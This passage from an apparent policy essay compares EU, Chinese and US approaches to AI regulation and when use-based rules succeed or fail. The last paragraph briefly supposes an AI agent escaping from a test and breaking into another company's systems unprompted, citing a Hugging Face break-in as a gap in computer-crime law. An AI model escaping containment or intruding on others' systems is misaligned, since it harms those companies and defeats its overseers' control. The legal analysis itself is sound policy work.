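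The duties also differ in substance. The EU requires the most capable models to be tested for dangerous abilities, a duty that took longer to work out and that China's 2023 rule does not include. The dates alone therefore do not show that China dealt with the same problem in a quarter of the time.

### Where rules on uses worked

Rules on uses worked well when the harm was tied to a recognisable use, such as collecting face data or selling a device to detect one disease. Legislators did not need to predict AlexNet to write the Illinois biometric law or American medical device law, and both would still have applied if the companies had switched to Transformers.

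They did less well when people used a general assistant for something the law covers, such as hiring or diagnosis. A regulator then has no dedicated product to inspect and may never learn that an employer used AI. Legislators can partly fix this by putting duties on whoever makes the decision, as Colorado did, or on makers who can foresee a harmful use, as the EU did with sexual images.

Rules on particular uses of AI worked least well when harm could occur before the AI was put to any use, or outside the uses the rules listed, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Even computer-crime law may not cover such a case. The main British and American offences require a person who intends to get into a computer without permission, and there may be no such person if an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's systems without anyone asking it to.
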